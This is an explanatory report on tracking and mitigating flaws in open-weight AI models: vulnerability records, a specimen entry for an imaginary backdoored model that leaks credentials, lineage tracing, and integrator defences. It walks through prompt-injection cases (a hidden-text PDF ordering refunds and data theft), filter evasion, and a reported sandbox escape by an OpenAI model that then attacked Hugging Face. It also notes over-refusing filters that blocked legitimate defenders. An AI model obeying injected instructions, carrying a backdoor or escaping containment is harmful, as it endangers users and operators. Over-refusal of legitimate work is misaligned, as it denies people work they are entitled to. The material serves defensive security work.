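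The smallest group is sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. If the classifier wrongly put one in 500 of the other records into this group, those errors would account for about 250 of its 670 records. The count also depends on how often people report such vulnerabilities and assign them identifiers, which may have little to do with how often they occur. For example, a jailbreak that a company refuses to accept as a vulnerability probably won't be included.

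Even records of attacks on a model's behaviour may name an application. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection that let an attacker steal the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a service for developing software. The record gives ranges of affected GitLab versions, so a scanner can use it as usual. The CWE category attributes such flaws to how the product builds its prompts.

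A more recent record in GCVE, CVE-2026-78379, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves an action, and then run code on the agent's computer. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. Both records are useful to people who run the named software, but they wouldn't help a company that had built its own assistant on the same model and wanted to know how easily that model follows injected instructions.

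### Databases outside the CVE Program

Several other databases collect AI failures, including failures that would not qualify for a CVE identifier. They differ in what a single entry describes.

| Database | What an entry describes | Can an integrator match it to a file? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A failure in a model, dataset or system, including bias and poor performance | Sometimes, by the name of the model |
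| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, mostly taken from news reports | Rarely, because entries centre on the event and the organisations involved |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for attacking AI systems, or a case in which someone used one | No, because a technique may work on many models |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI | A jailbreak or similar weakness that a researcher has submitted | Sometimes, by the names of the models tested |

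AVID and 0DIN come closest to what an integrator needs, but a matching model name is weak evidence that the integrator's copy is vulnerable. "Llama 3.3" could refer to Meta's original file, a 4-bit copy or somebody's fine-tuned version, and these may behave very differently under the same attack. An integrator would still have to run the attack on its own copy.

The AI Incident Database is more useful for seeing what goes wrong in practice. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, an entry can record the harm even when nobody outside the hospital knows which model it used. ATLAS helps a security team decide what to test. Neither gives a scanner enough information to flag a particular weight file. FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports could make it easier to share information among such databases, but would not supply details that the finder left out.

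### A specimen record for a weight file

An integrator would need a record that identifies the exact file and explains how to test altered copies of it. The example below is for an imaginary model, Heron-7B, whose developer found a backdoor in the weights it published. The CVE Program reserves identifiers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples. The last column shows whether the program's rules call for the information.

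| Field | Specimen entry | In the CVE rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0417 | Yes |
| Product and version | Heron-7B, revision 1 | Yes |
| File hash | The full SHA-256 value of the weight file | No |
| Type of flaw | Backdoor: when a trigger is present, the model sends a project's credentials to an outside address | Yes |
| Test conditions | 16-bit weights, the developer's chat template, no system prompt, fixed sampling settings | No |
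| Test procedure | Run 400 coding tasks once with the trigger and once without it; a script checks for an attempt to send credentials | No |
| Failure rate with the trigger | 372 of 400, or 93% (95% interval: 90.5% to 95.5%) | No |
| Failure rate without the trigger | 0 of 400 (95% upper limit: 0.75%) | No |
| 4-bit version | Affected: 360 of 400, or 90% (87.1% to 92.9%) | Status only |
| Medical fine-tuned version | Affected: 164 of 400, or 41% (36.2% to 45.8%) | Status only |
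| Merge with another model | Unknown: nobody has tested it | Status only |
| Fixed version | Revision 2, with its own hash; 0 of 400 failures with the trigger (upper limit: 0.75%) | Version only |
| Mitigations | Block unapproved outgoing connections; keep credentials where the model can't read them | No |
| Public reference | The developer's advisory | Yes |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. The integrator calculates the hash of its own copy and compares it with the one in the record. If they match, the integrator has the affected file, even under a different name. But changing even one weight produces a different hash, so a mismatch does not show that a derivative is safe.

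The list of derivatives covers some of those altered copies. The CVE Program already lets authorities mark products as affected, unaffected or unknown, which works well for derivatives. But derivatives are still hard to find when uploaders don't name the parent model. The test procedure is for everyone whose copy is missing from the list, including a company that fine-tuned Heron-7B in private.

Ordinary software either contains the faulty lines of code or doesn't, but the backdoor in the medical version works only some of the time. The record therefore gives a failure rate p measured over n tests, and an approximate 95% interval:

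p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 372 failures in 400 tests, p is 0.93 and the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side.

The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Instead, the developer can find the largest failure rate that would still produce 400 clean tests one time in 20:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.75%

Revision 2 could therefore still leak credentials in up to about one triggered task out of 134. The developer would need around 30,000 clean tests to lower this limit to one in 10,000. These figures allow only for chance and don't account for a second, undiscovered trigger or for tasks very different from the 400 in the test.

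A public test procedure would reveal Heron-7B's trigger to attackers. If the developer kept the trigger private, people running the original file could still identify that file by its hash, but the makers of derivatives couldn't test their own versions until the developer gave them access.

For a jailbreak, the record would also need to include how many attempts the attacker had and how often the model gave harmful answers without the jailbreak. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the attack made much difference. Severity would have to depend on the product that uses the model. A record could describe what an attacker gains if the model can run commands or read private files, and each integrator could work out whether that applies to their product.

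A numbering authority could already put all of this in the description or a linked advisory. A person could read it there, but a scanner would have no reliable way to find the hash or compare failure rates. Scanners would also have to start hashing weight files, which can be many gigabytes.

Changes people already want for software could supply some of the missing information. Olandt recommended package URLs, standard addresses that identify a component by where its maker published it. Companies can include them in a software bill of materials, the list of components in a product. If a package URL pointed to a model's repository and exact revision, an integrator could search that list for Heron-7B, although the URL would not identify a renamed copy from another site.

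There may be an opportunity to add such fields, because NIST, which runs the NVD, asked in August 2026 for advice on modernising it. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, is a response to that request. Hashes and package URLs would be the easiest to add, since software records could use them too. Test procedures and failure rates would require numbering authorities to judge statistical evidence, a task that needed a panel of specialists in the OLMo trial.

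## How a corrected model reaches the copies already in use

In the record for Heron-7B, the imaginary model with a backdoor, the developer lists revision 2 as the fixed version. An integrator that runs the developer's own file can download revision 2, test it and switch to it. Many integrators run a version that somebody else fine-tuned or compressed from revision 1, so they have to wait for that person to fix it or fix it themselves.

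### From the upload to the product

Suppose a clinic's software uses a 4-bit copy of a medical version of Heron-7B. The correction reaches the clinic in four steps:

1. The developer uploads revision 2 to the hosting site.
2. The maker of the medical version repeats the fine-tuning on revision 2, or adds the published difference in weights to the old medical version, and tests the result.
3. Whoever publishes the 4-bit copy compresses the new medical version and checks that the repair has survived.
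4. The integrator tests the new copy in its product and installs it.

Each step depends on the one before, so the losses multiply. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of holders adopt the fix at each of the last three steps. The share of products that receive it is then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

| Assumption | Products that receive the fix |
|---|---|
| 60% adopt it at each of the three steps | 22% |
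| Everyone adopts it at one step, and 60% at the other two | 36% |
| 84% adopt it at each step | 59% |
| Half of all products use a serving company that installs the fix for them; the rest follow the first row | 61% |

Persuading one large serving company can therefore achieve as much as a big improvement at every step of the chain. The calculation assumes that all derivatives are equally popular and that each holder decides independently. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true, but the multiplication shows how a fix can miss most products even when most people at each step cooperate.

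### New files and old names

Hugging Face stores successive versions of a model's repository and gives each one a 40-character revision code. A program that names only the repository gets the newest files the next time it downloads the model. Developers can instead write an exact revision into the program, which they call pinning. It then keeps loading the same files until somebody edits the program.

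Pinning a model to one revision is a sensible precaution, and it would have kept out the chat templates that an attacker rewrote in two malicious models. But it also keeps out a developer's correction, so an integrator that pins its models needs someone to watch for new revisions.

An integrator that doesn't pin a revision or keep records may not know which files it has been running. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), an experiment on how outdated documents mislead models, lists the exact revisions of the Llama and Qwen models it used. The researchers had not logged the revisions of two MedGemma models, Google's models for medicine, so they listed the ones on the site on 8 August 2026. If Google announced a flaw in one MedGemma revision, they could not be sure whether they had used it.

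A developer may also publish a correction as a new model with a new name. Programs that load the model by its old name will then keep getting the old weights, even if they aren't pinned to a specific version.

In ordinary software, version numbers help users judge such a release. Under the common system of semantic versioning, a change from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 means a bug fix that should not break anything, while a change to 3.0.0 means larger differences. Hugging Face has no such system. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different ways of naming them. For about 41% of changes to weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change. Major and minor versions did not differ significantly in the kinds of change they contained,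 which suggests that uploaders often choose the numbers arbitrarily. When "v1.1" replaces "v1", an integrator can't tell from the name whether the developer has removed a backdoor or improved the model's French.

Most uploaders also make few changes after release. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits, which are saved changes to a repository. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes and the mean was 52.6 days, so many changes came in quick bursts, some of them automatic uploads during training, and a few came much later. A commit may change only the documentation, so corrections to the weights must be rarer than these figures suggest. The figures are also three years old.

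### Family trees with missing parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders had named. One tree began with a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. The other 128 models all descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. If the makers of those two versions ignored a correction from IBM, none of the 128 would receive it through its parent.

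Long chains are common enough to matter. The researchers counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned model, excluding merges. In 40,922 of them (21%), the parent was itself fine-tuned from another model. Some models were nearly 40 generations from the start of their family.

Derivatives also tend to have less thorough documentation than their parents. A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates they were generated automatically. An integrator that reads only the page for the version it downloaded is therefore unlikely to find a warning about the original unless the hosting site adds one.

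The hosting site would struggle to put warnings on the pages of all affected models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face had a listed parent. Some of the others are original models with no parent, but many derivatives are missing from the family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew.

Even when a model's parent is recorded, a program may have to look in more than one place to find it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports one model whose parent was named only in its documentation and another whose parent was named only in its configuration file. No one checks that the uploader has named the right parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that honest mistakes, such as a missing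 entry or a copy re-uploaded by a third party, are enough to break the record.

Knowing a model's lineage helps with security even before a corrected model exists. The same paper cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that attack prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models. If someone finds such an attack on Qwen, developers of Qwen derivatives have more reason than other developers to test for it. The paper also cites Zhong and Raghunathan's method of detecting backdoors, which uses the base model's weights and works less well without them.

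### Recovering a parent from the weights

A model's weights may reveal its parent even when nobody has recorded it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples weights from the same positions in different models and compares the values. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of an independently trained model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

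This comparison, unlike a file hash, still works on altered copies. In the researchers' test, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

They then tested the tool on 15 public models and eight possible parents. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and it made no false matches among the 107 wrong pairings. The result is promising, but the test was small, and the makers of these models had openly documented their parentage. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter the weights to defeat such comparisons.

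The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in model A, 0.20 in model B and 0.41 in the merged model. If A's share is α, then

0.50α + 0.20(1 − α) = 0.41, so α = 0.7

The merged model is therefore 70% A and 30% B. One weight could match by coincidence, so the tool finds the shares that best fit about 500,000 sampled weights. In one test, its estimates were within about 0.01 of the shares the model's maker had published. Someone responding to a flaw in A could use such estimates to decide which merges to test first.

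Closely related parent models are hard to tell apart, which is the main limitation for tracking corrections. A fine-tuned model can resemble both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B too closely for the tool to identify which one is its parent. A flawed revision and its repaired successor may be even more alike, especially if the developer changed only a few layers. The tool might show that a medical model descends from Heron-7B but not whether it came from the revision with the backdoor, so the medical model's maker would still have to run the test in the vulnerability record.

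### Why integrators keep the old model

The best evidence on the last step comes from open-source software projects. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for Python projects that load models from Hugging Face and selected 323 active ones with regular releases. They then compared each release with the next and recorded which models and ordinary software libraries had changed.

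| | Models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between releases with any change | 406 of 2,814 (14.4%) | 1,073 of 2,814 (38.1%) |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements with a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a new version | Not measured | 38.9% |

Projects replaced a model in only 25 of the 2,814 steps, or about 0.9%. They mostly added new models and left the old ones in place. The model they added most often was bert-base-uncased, which Google released in 2018.

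Developers had given reasons for 328 of the 1,426 changes to models, and the researchers sorted these reasons into 20 categories. The most common reasons were that a project needed a new function or better tests. No category was specifically about security. One category, with 11 changes, covered updates to a model or to software it depends on.

The researchers tracked the names of models, so these figures do not show how many projects installed corrected weights released under the same name. A project that doesn't pin its models may have received several such corrections without anyone editing its code. A correction published under a new name would probably reach few projects, since very few replace one model with another. Less active projects, which the researchers left out, are presumably even slower to switch. Companies with security teams might do better, but nobody can observe their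 products in the same way.

Replacing a model takes work even when the download is free. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) examined the problems that developers reported when they reused models. It found 118 problems with the surrounding software, including 42 cases of incompatibility, such as models that would not run with the version of a library that the project already used. A repaired revision with the same design should avoid most of these problems, so the model's developers have a good reason to correct the existing model as well as offer a newer one.

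The integrator still has to retest the product. A change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse a nurse's question about an overdose, and the clinic's software company can't rule this out by inspecting the changed weights. The company may also have to adjust any prompts and filters it tuned to the old model's behavior. Delaying the update can be reasonable when the flaw is minor and a mistake in the new version could hurt patients.

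Some integrators never hear about the correction. A model developer can build a partial contact list by requiring people to give their details before downloading, as Meta does for Llama. The list omits anyone who gets the files from somebody else, and the requirement can drive people away. One developer in the study by Banyongrakkul and colleagues switched to another model to avoid the old one's licence agreement and account requirement.

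Horwitz and colleagues note that private repositories hold many more models than public ones. Outsiders can find some private copies when owners leave their servers open to the internet. In 2025, researchers at Cisco's Talos group found more than 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. About a fifth were serving models that a stranger could use. Such a search can help a coordinator find careless owners, but it misses every server behind a firewall and doesn't show whether the weights on a server are out of date.

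### Taking a model down

A developer that can't update old copies may try to stop people from getting new ones. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it within about a day. The team explained that it had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights and uploaded copies to their own Hugging Face accounts, so the models remained available.

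Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, had been public for almost two years when the company Runway deleted its original page on Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that loaded the model from that address stopped working until their developers pointed them to another copy. A copy soon appeared under a different account. In November 2026, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four models fine-tuned from it in a test of 13 public image models. The researchers may have used copies they already had, but the model was clearly still in circulation.

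Deleting a model's page gets the attention of people whose programs download from it, but if they switch to an identical copy, they keep the flaw and the original developer can no longer send them a correction through that page. Leaving the page up with a prominent warning and a link to repaired weights would often be more useful. Deleting it makes more sense when the developer has no repair to offer or when the files are dangerous to open.

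A correction can also start in someone else's copy of a model. In January 2025, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found errors in the chat template and text-processing settings that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. Unsloth released corrected versions, and Microsoft then adopted the fixes in its own repository, so anyone who downloaded Phi-4 from Microsoft after that received them.

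Microsoft could check those fixes easily because they were short changes to text files. A developer who received repaired weights from a stranger would find it much harder to decide whether to use them, since the stranger might have added a backdoor. The developer would be safer asking for the method and training examples and repeating the repair in-house. The research team that retrained a Qwen model to resist injected instructions published its attacks, so Alibaba could use them to repeat that repair.

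### Signatures and inventories

Before a company can replace a flawed model, it has to find the products that contain it. Markovic reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

A signature doesn't show whether a file is current. The signature on revision 1 of Heron-7B would remain valid after the developer discovered the backdoor, because the file would still be the one the developer published. The developer could also publish a signed list of withdrawn revisions, and integrators could set their software to check it before loading a model.

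A product's bill of materials lists the models it contains. A useful entry would include the model's repository, exact revision, file hash, parent model and any adapters. The integrator would then not have to ask every team what it has installed.

| Means of tracing | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file is the one the publisher released | The publisher has since withdrawn that file |
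| File hash | The file is identical to the affected one, even under another name | Any altered copy |
| Comparison of weights | The probable parent of an altered copy | Which of two similar revisions was the parent |
| Bill of materials | Which products contain the model | Models that nobody listed, or listed under the wrong parent |

Politicians have become interested in such inventories for a different reason. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. During a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that such models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

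The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report warns that removing the models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

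The estimate of years comes from the history of network equipment. When the chairmen discuss models directly, they write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment. These estimates are compatible because one company might need months to replace a model it knows about, while a whole economy could take years to find every copy. But the chairmen offer an analogy rather than a measurement, and they are arguing for restrictions on Chinese models and support for American ones.

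Smalley reports that the 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for establishing where models come from. The bill of materials would help with patching whatever one thinks of the recommended policy on China, because a company that could use it to find every Qwen derivative to remove could also find every one that needs a correction from Alibaba.

Such a list is only as complete as the information suppliers provide. The clinic in the earlier example buys finished software and may not know that it contains a language model, let alone a compressed copy of a medical version of Heron-7B. Its supplier can list the 4-bit file it downloaded, but can name Heron-7B only if the people who fine-tuned and compressed the model recorded which model they started from.

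## What an integrator can do without a patch

The clinic's software supplier may learn about the backdoor in Heron-7B weeks before anyone publishes a corrected medical version. The supplier could try to retrain the model, but its customers would be exposed in the meantime. It can act faster by changing the system around the model or by withdrawing the model from use.

Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, guidance for companies that run such models. Scovetta (2026) announced it that October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Markovic, the guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. The examples here illustrate what each category could mean for the clinic.

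| Category | Possible example in the clinic's software |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An attacker gets the model to hand over a password |
| Data protection | The model shows one patient's record to another |
| Content | The model explains how to make a poison |
| Human and AI interaction | A nurse trusts a wrong dose without checking it |
| Bias | The model takes some patients' pain less seriously than others' |

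According to the guidance, a system's risk depends on the model's use and safeguards as well as on whether its weights are open. It advises companies to establish where a model came from before testing its behaviour, because tests can't identify a file. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding assistant, which passed every test that lacked the trigger, supports checking the source first.

Both companies would gain if integrators bought more protection, although checking a signature costs almost nothing. Microsoft sells security services including Defender, Purview and Sentinel, and NVIDIA sells NIM, a packaged way of running models. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* describes open source as a security argument that NVIDIA wants to claim as its own.

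Model Risk Bench, a set of tools from NVIDIA and its partners, includes tests to go with the guidance. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that Cisco contributed models and tools for checking code, tool use, personal data and lineage. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) says that Scale, which sells a retraining service, built new tests for the risks that had no public test.

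### Confirm the file

The integrator first has to find out whether the warning applies to its copy of the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes two claims that a signature can support: an integrity claim, which ties a named signer to a file with a particular hash, and a provenance claim, which describes how the model was produced. An integrity claim is enough to identify an unaltered copy, but the maker of a fine-tuned version would need to sign a provenance claim that names the parent model.

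Without such a claim, the integrator can compare weights or behaviour, but a resemblance can mislead. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* looked at which models most resembled 46 members of NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Qwen models made up 28.1% of the closest matches for Nemotron models built on Qwen weights and 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. Two models can look alike because their developers used similar designs or training data. An integrator whose model resembles Qwen should therefore test for Qwen's flaw rather than assume it is there.

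### Reproduce the flaw

Next, the integrator runs the reported attack on its own version, first through the finished product and then on the model alone. If the attack works on the model alone but not through the product, something in the product is already stopping it. The test should use the product's real settings, because a guard model with the wrong setting made jailbreaks easier in the OLMo trial.

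A few clean results prove little, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in all 20 attempts. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A computer can run 60 attempts in minutes if the finder has published a test. If not, a scanner may help. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* starts with garak, a free program that tries known kinds of attack on a model, and compares the results with thresholds the company has set.

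An integrator may also find a mitigation by testing several settings. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports tests of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS, a benchmark with 500 dangerous requests. The model had a risk score of 56.4 when it answered immediately and 25.8 when it reasoned first. Retraining the version that answered immediately lowered its score only to 38.1. An integrator that had turned reasoning off to save money could therefore reduce this risk by turning it back on, though answers would be slower and more expensive.

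### Limit what the model can reach

A language model only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program reads that text and carries out actions such as sending an email or changing a record. The program can block an action whatever the model writes, so the integrator can limit the damage without understanding the flaw.

Limiting a program's connections to a short list of approved addresses works against injected instructions and backdoors that steal data. ProjectDiscovery's researchers warned that almost nothing companies now run would detect their backdoor, but this limit would keep it from sending stolen credentials to an attacker even if nobody noticed the theft.

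Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent can search all 40,000 customer records, refund up to $2,000 at a time, and email anyone. Its model obeys instructions hidden in documents about 20% of the time. An attacker sends a complaint with a PDF attached. The PDF contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to refund $2,000 and email the customer list to an outside address.

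The shop can't repair the model, so it changes the program around it:

1. The program opens only the records of the customer who is logged in. The model can't choose a different account.
2. Refunds go to the card that paid for the order. The program pays up to $50 automatically, once per order, and sends larger refunds to an employee.
3. The agent can write only to the address on the customer's account.

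The table is based on the assumptions that the attacker makes 150 attempts, each on a separate order, and that a filter, where the shop has one, catches 90% of them.

| Protection | Average number of successful attacks | Other customers' records at risk | Average loss from refunds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40,000 | $60,000 |
| Filter only | 3 | 40,000 | $6,000 |
| Permission limits only | 30 | None | $1,500 |
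| Both | 3 | None | $150 |

With only the filter, each attempt still has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one gets through, which is enough to lose the whole customer list, is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The permission limits protect the list because the agent no longer has access to it, though the model is still as easy to fool. The filter would probably do worse in practice, since an attacker who finds wording it misses can reuse that wording.

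The shop has to enforce these limits in ordinary code. If it only adds "never refund more than $50" to the system prompt, the limit holds only if the model follows that instruction over a conflicting one, which is what this model fails to do. Zentera, a security vendor, makes the same point when it distinguishes detecting bad behaviour from authorising an action.

The limits add two hours of work a day if the shop handles 60 larger refunds and each takes an employee two minutes. Some risk also remains. The agent still has to be able to write to customers, so a hidden instruction could make it tell an honest customer to phone a fraudster. The shop also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the application automatically fetched an image whose address contained the data.

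*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. An instruction hidden in a document therefore can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against the integrator's rules before every action. It completed 77% of a benchmark's simulated tasks, such as banking and booking travel, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a modest loss for a much stronger guarantee, but the integrator has to write the rules, and a document can still put false information into an answer.

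Agents that write and run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps their commands away from other systems. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) describes a platform built around sandboxes and hardware-based monitoring. But an OpenAI model broke out of a sandbox during a test in July 2026, according to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* (2026).

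Limiting a model's permissions does little when the harm is in its answer. Zentera cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which irrelevant details in a request made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. The programmer still has to receive the code, so the remedy is to check it.

### Filter inputs and outputs

Some filters look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a password or credit card number. Others are guard models, usually smaller language models that score how dangerous each message seems. The integrator chooses the score at which to block a message. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

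Filters are the main mitigation for jailbreaks. NVIDIA's free NeMo Guardrails software is designed to catch jailbreaks, injected instructions and breaches of company policy. An output filter can also block some memorised personal data and stolen credentials. Filters are weak against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, because the trigger may be an innocent-looking phrase.

A well-made filter can be very effective on a narrow subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic used 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts to test filters aimed mainly at chemical weapons. The filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic built these filters for its own closed model, and few integrators could put in as much work.

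Attackers who adapt to a filter do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including several guard models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Aim Security's Copilot attack also got past a Microsoft filter for injected instructions, using an email that was worded as if to a human reader and never mentioned an AI.

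An integrator should distrust a vendor's score for a filter unless the testers were trying to defeat that filter. A filter that misses some attacks is still useful against people who copy a published jailbreak without understanding it, who may be most of the attackers in the first days after disclosure.

False refusals can also do harm. The OpenAI model that escaped in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*, Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to defend itself because their safeguards did not distinguish attackers from defenders. It used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A filter that blocks every question about lethal doses could likewise block the clinic's legitimate questions.

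Attacks are usually rare, so even an accurate filter may mostly block honest people. Suppose that a product receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will stop

- 9 attacks
- about 100 harmless messages

Only about one in 12 blocked messages is an attack. That may be tolerable if the product responds by asking the user to rephrase, but not if it closes the user's account.

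Scale AI measured a similar trade-off when it retrained Nemotron. FORTRESS pairs its dangerous requests with 500 harmless ones that look like them. With reasoning on, the first stage of retraining cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut it to 15.3, but refusals of the harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Ordinary users would presumably be refused less often than that, since the harmless requests are chosen to look suspicious. An integrator can test a filter the same way, with pairs taken from its own product. The clinic might pair a request for help poisoning someone with a nurse's question about treating an overdose.

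### Monitor use

Monitoring means recording what users ask, what the model answers and which actions the agent attempts, then alerting someone to suspicious patterns. It can reveal an attack spread over many messages that would each pass a filter.

Monitoring mostly limits how long an attack lasts. An attacker who copies 100 records an hour gets 200 if someone intervenes after two hours, and 33,600 if nobody notices for two weeks. The integrator therefore needs someone who will read the alerts and can switch the agent off. The logs can also be sensitive. A clinic's logs would contain patients' questions and need as much protection as the patients' records.

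An integrator that runs the weights itself can also monitor the model's activations, which customers of a closed service can't see. IT之家 reports that the interpretability company Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on tools that check activations for signs of harmful intent. In principle, such a tool might detect that a model has been hijacked before the model acts. The integrator should still test the tool against attackers who adapt to it, as it would any other filter.

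### Switch models or withdraw the feature

An integrator can remove a flaw specific to one set of weights, such as a planted backdoor, by replacing the model. If a recent update introduced the flaw, the integrator can go back to the previous revision, provided it kept the file. Otherwise it needs a model from a different family, because another derivative of the same parent may share the flaw.

Switching to another model helps less with weaknesses that every model shares. Cisco's tests found large differences between models, so a new one may better resist jailbreaks or injected instructions, but the integrator would still need its permission limits. It would also have to retest the whole product. Curata's *Open-Weight Models in the Enterprise* says that changing the base model means repeating fine-tuning at an unpredictable cost, and risks making the product worse. An integrator can switch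 faster if it keeps a second model tested and ready.

The last option is to withdraw the feature until a repair exists. This makes most sense when a wrong answer could injure someone and neither a filter nor a permission limit can reliably prevent it. The integrator often needs to withdraw only part of the product. The furniture shop could end the PDF attack at once by stopping its agent from opening attachments, while still letting it answer questions about delivery. But attackers could still hide instructions in any other text the agent reads.

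### What a small integrator can afford

A company with three programmers can do several of these things. The times in this table are rough estimates for a simple product.

| Step | Work for a small integrator | What a hosting or serving company could do once |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the file | Minutes, if it recorded what it downloaded | Sign files and list withdrawn revisions |
| Reproduce the flaw | Hours, if there is a published test | Test every popular version and publish the results |
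| Limit permissions | A few days of ordinary programming | Supply templates with safe defaults |
| Filter | Hours to install, much longer to adjust | Maintain a filter that each customer can adjust |
| Monitor | Difficult without someone on call | Spot the same attack across many customers |
| Switch models | Days or weeks of retesting | Offer several models through the same interface |
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes, if the product has an off switch | Warn customers quickly |

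Permission limits are probably the best use of scarce time, because they don't require expertise in AI and will still work when the next flaw appears. The computing for retraining can be inexpensive. One of Scale AI's training runs, which taught a Nemotron model to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion, used 27 processor-hours and cost about $186. That figure excludes the work of the specialists who designed the training and the test, and a small company is unlikely to employ such people.

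Some suppliers already do part of this work for their customers. NVIDIA signs the models it distributes through NIM and audits their code and weights. Microsoft scans prominent models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models*. Microsoft also tells customers that no scan can detect every malicious action and that they must decide which model providers to trust.

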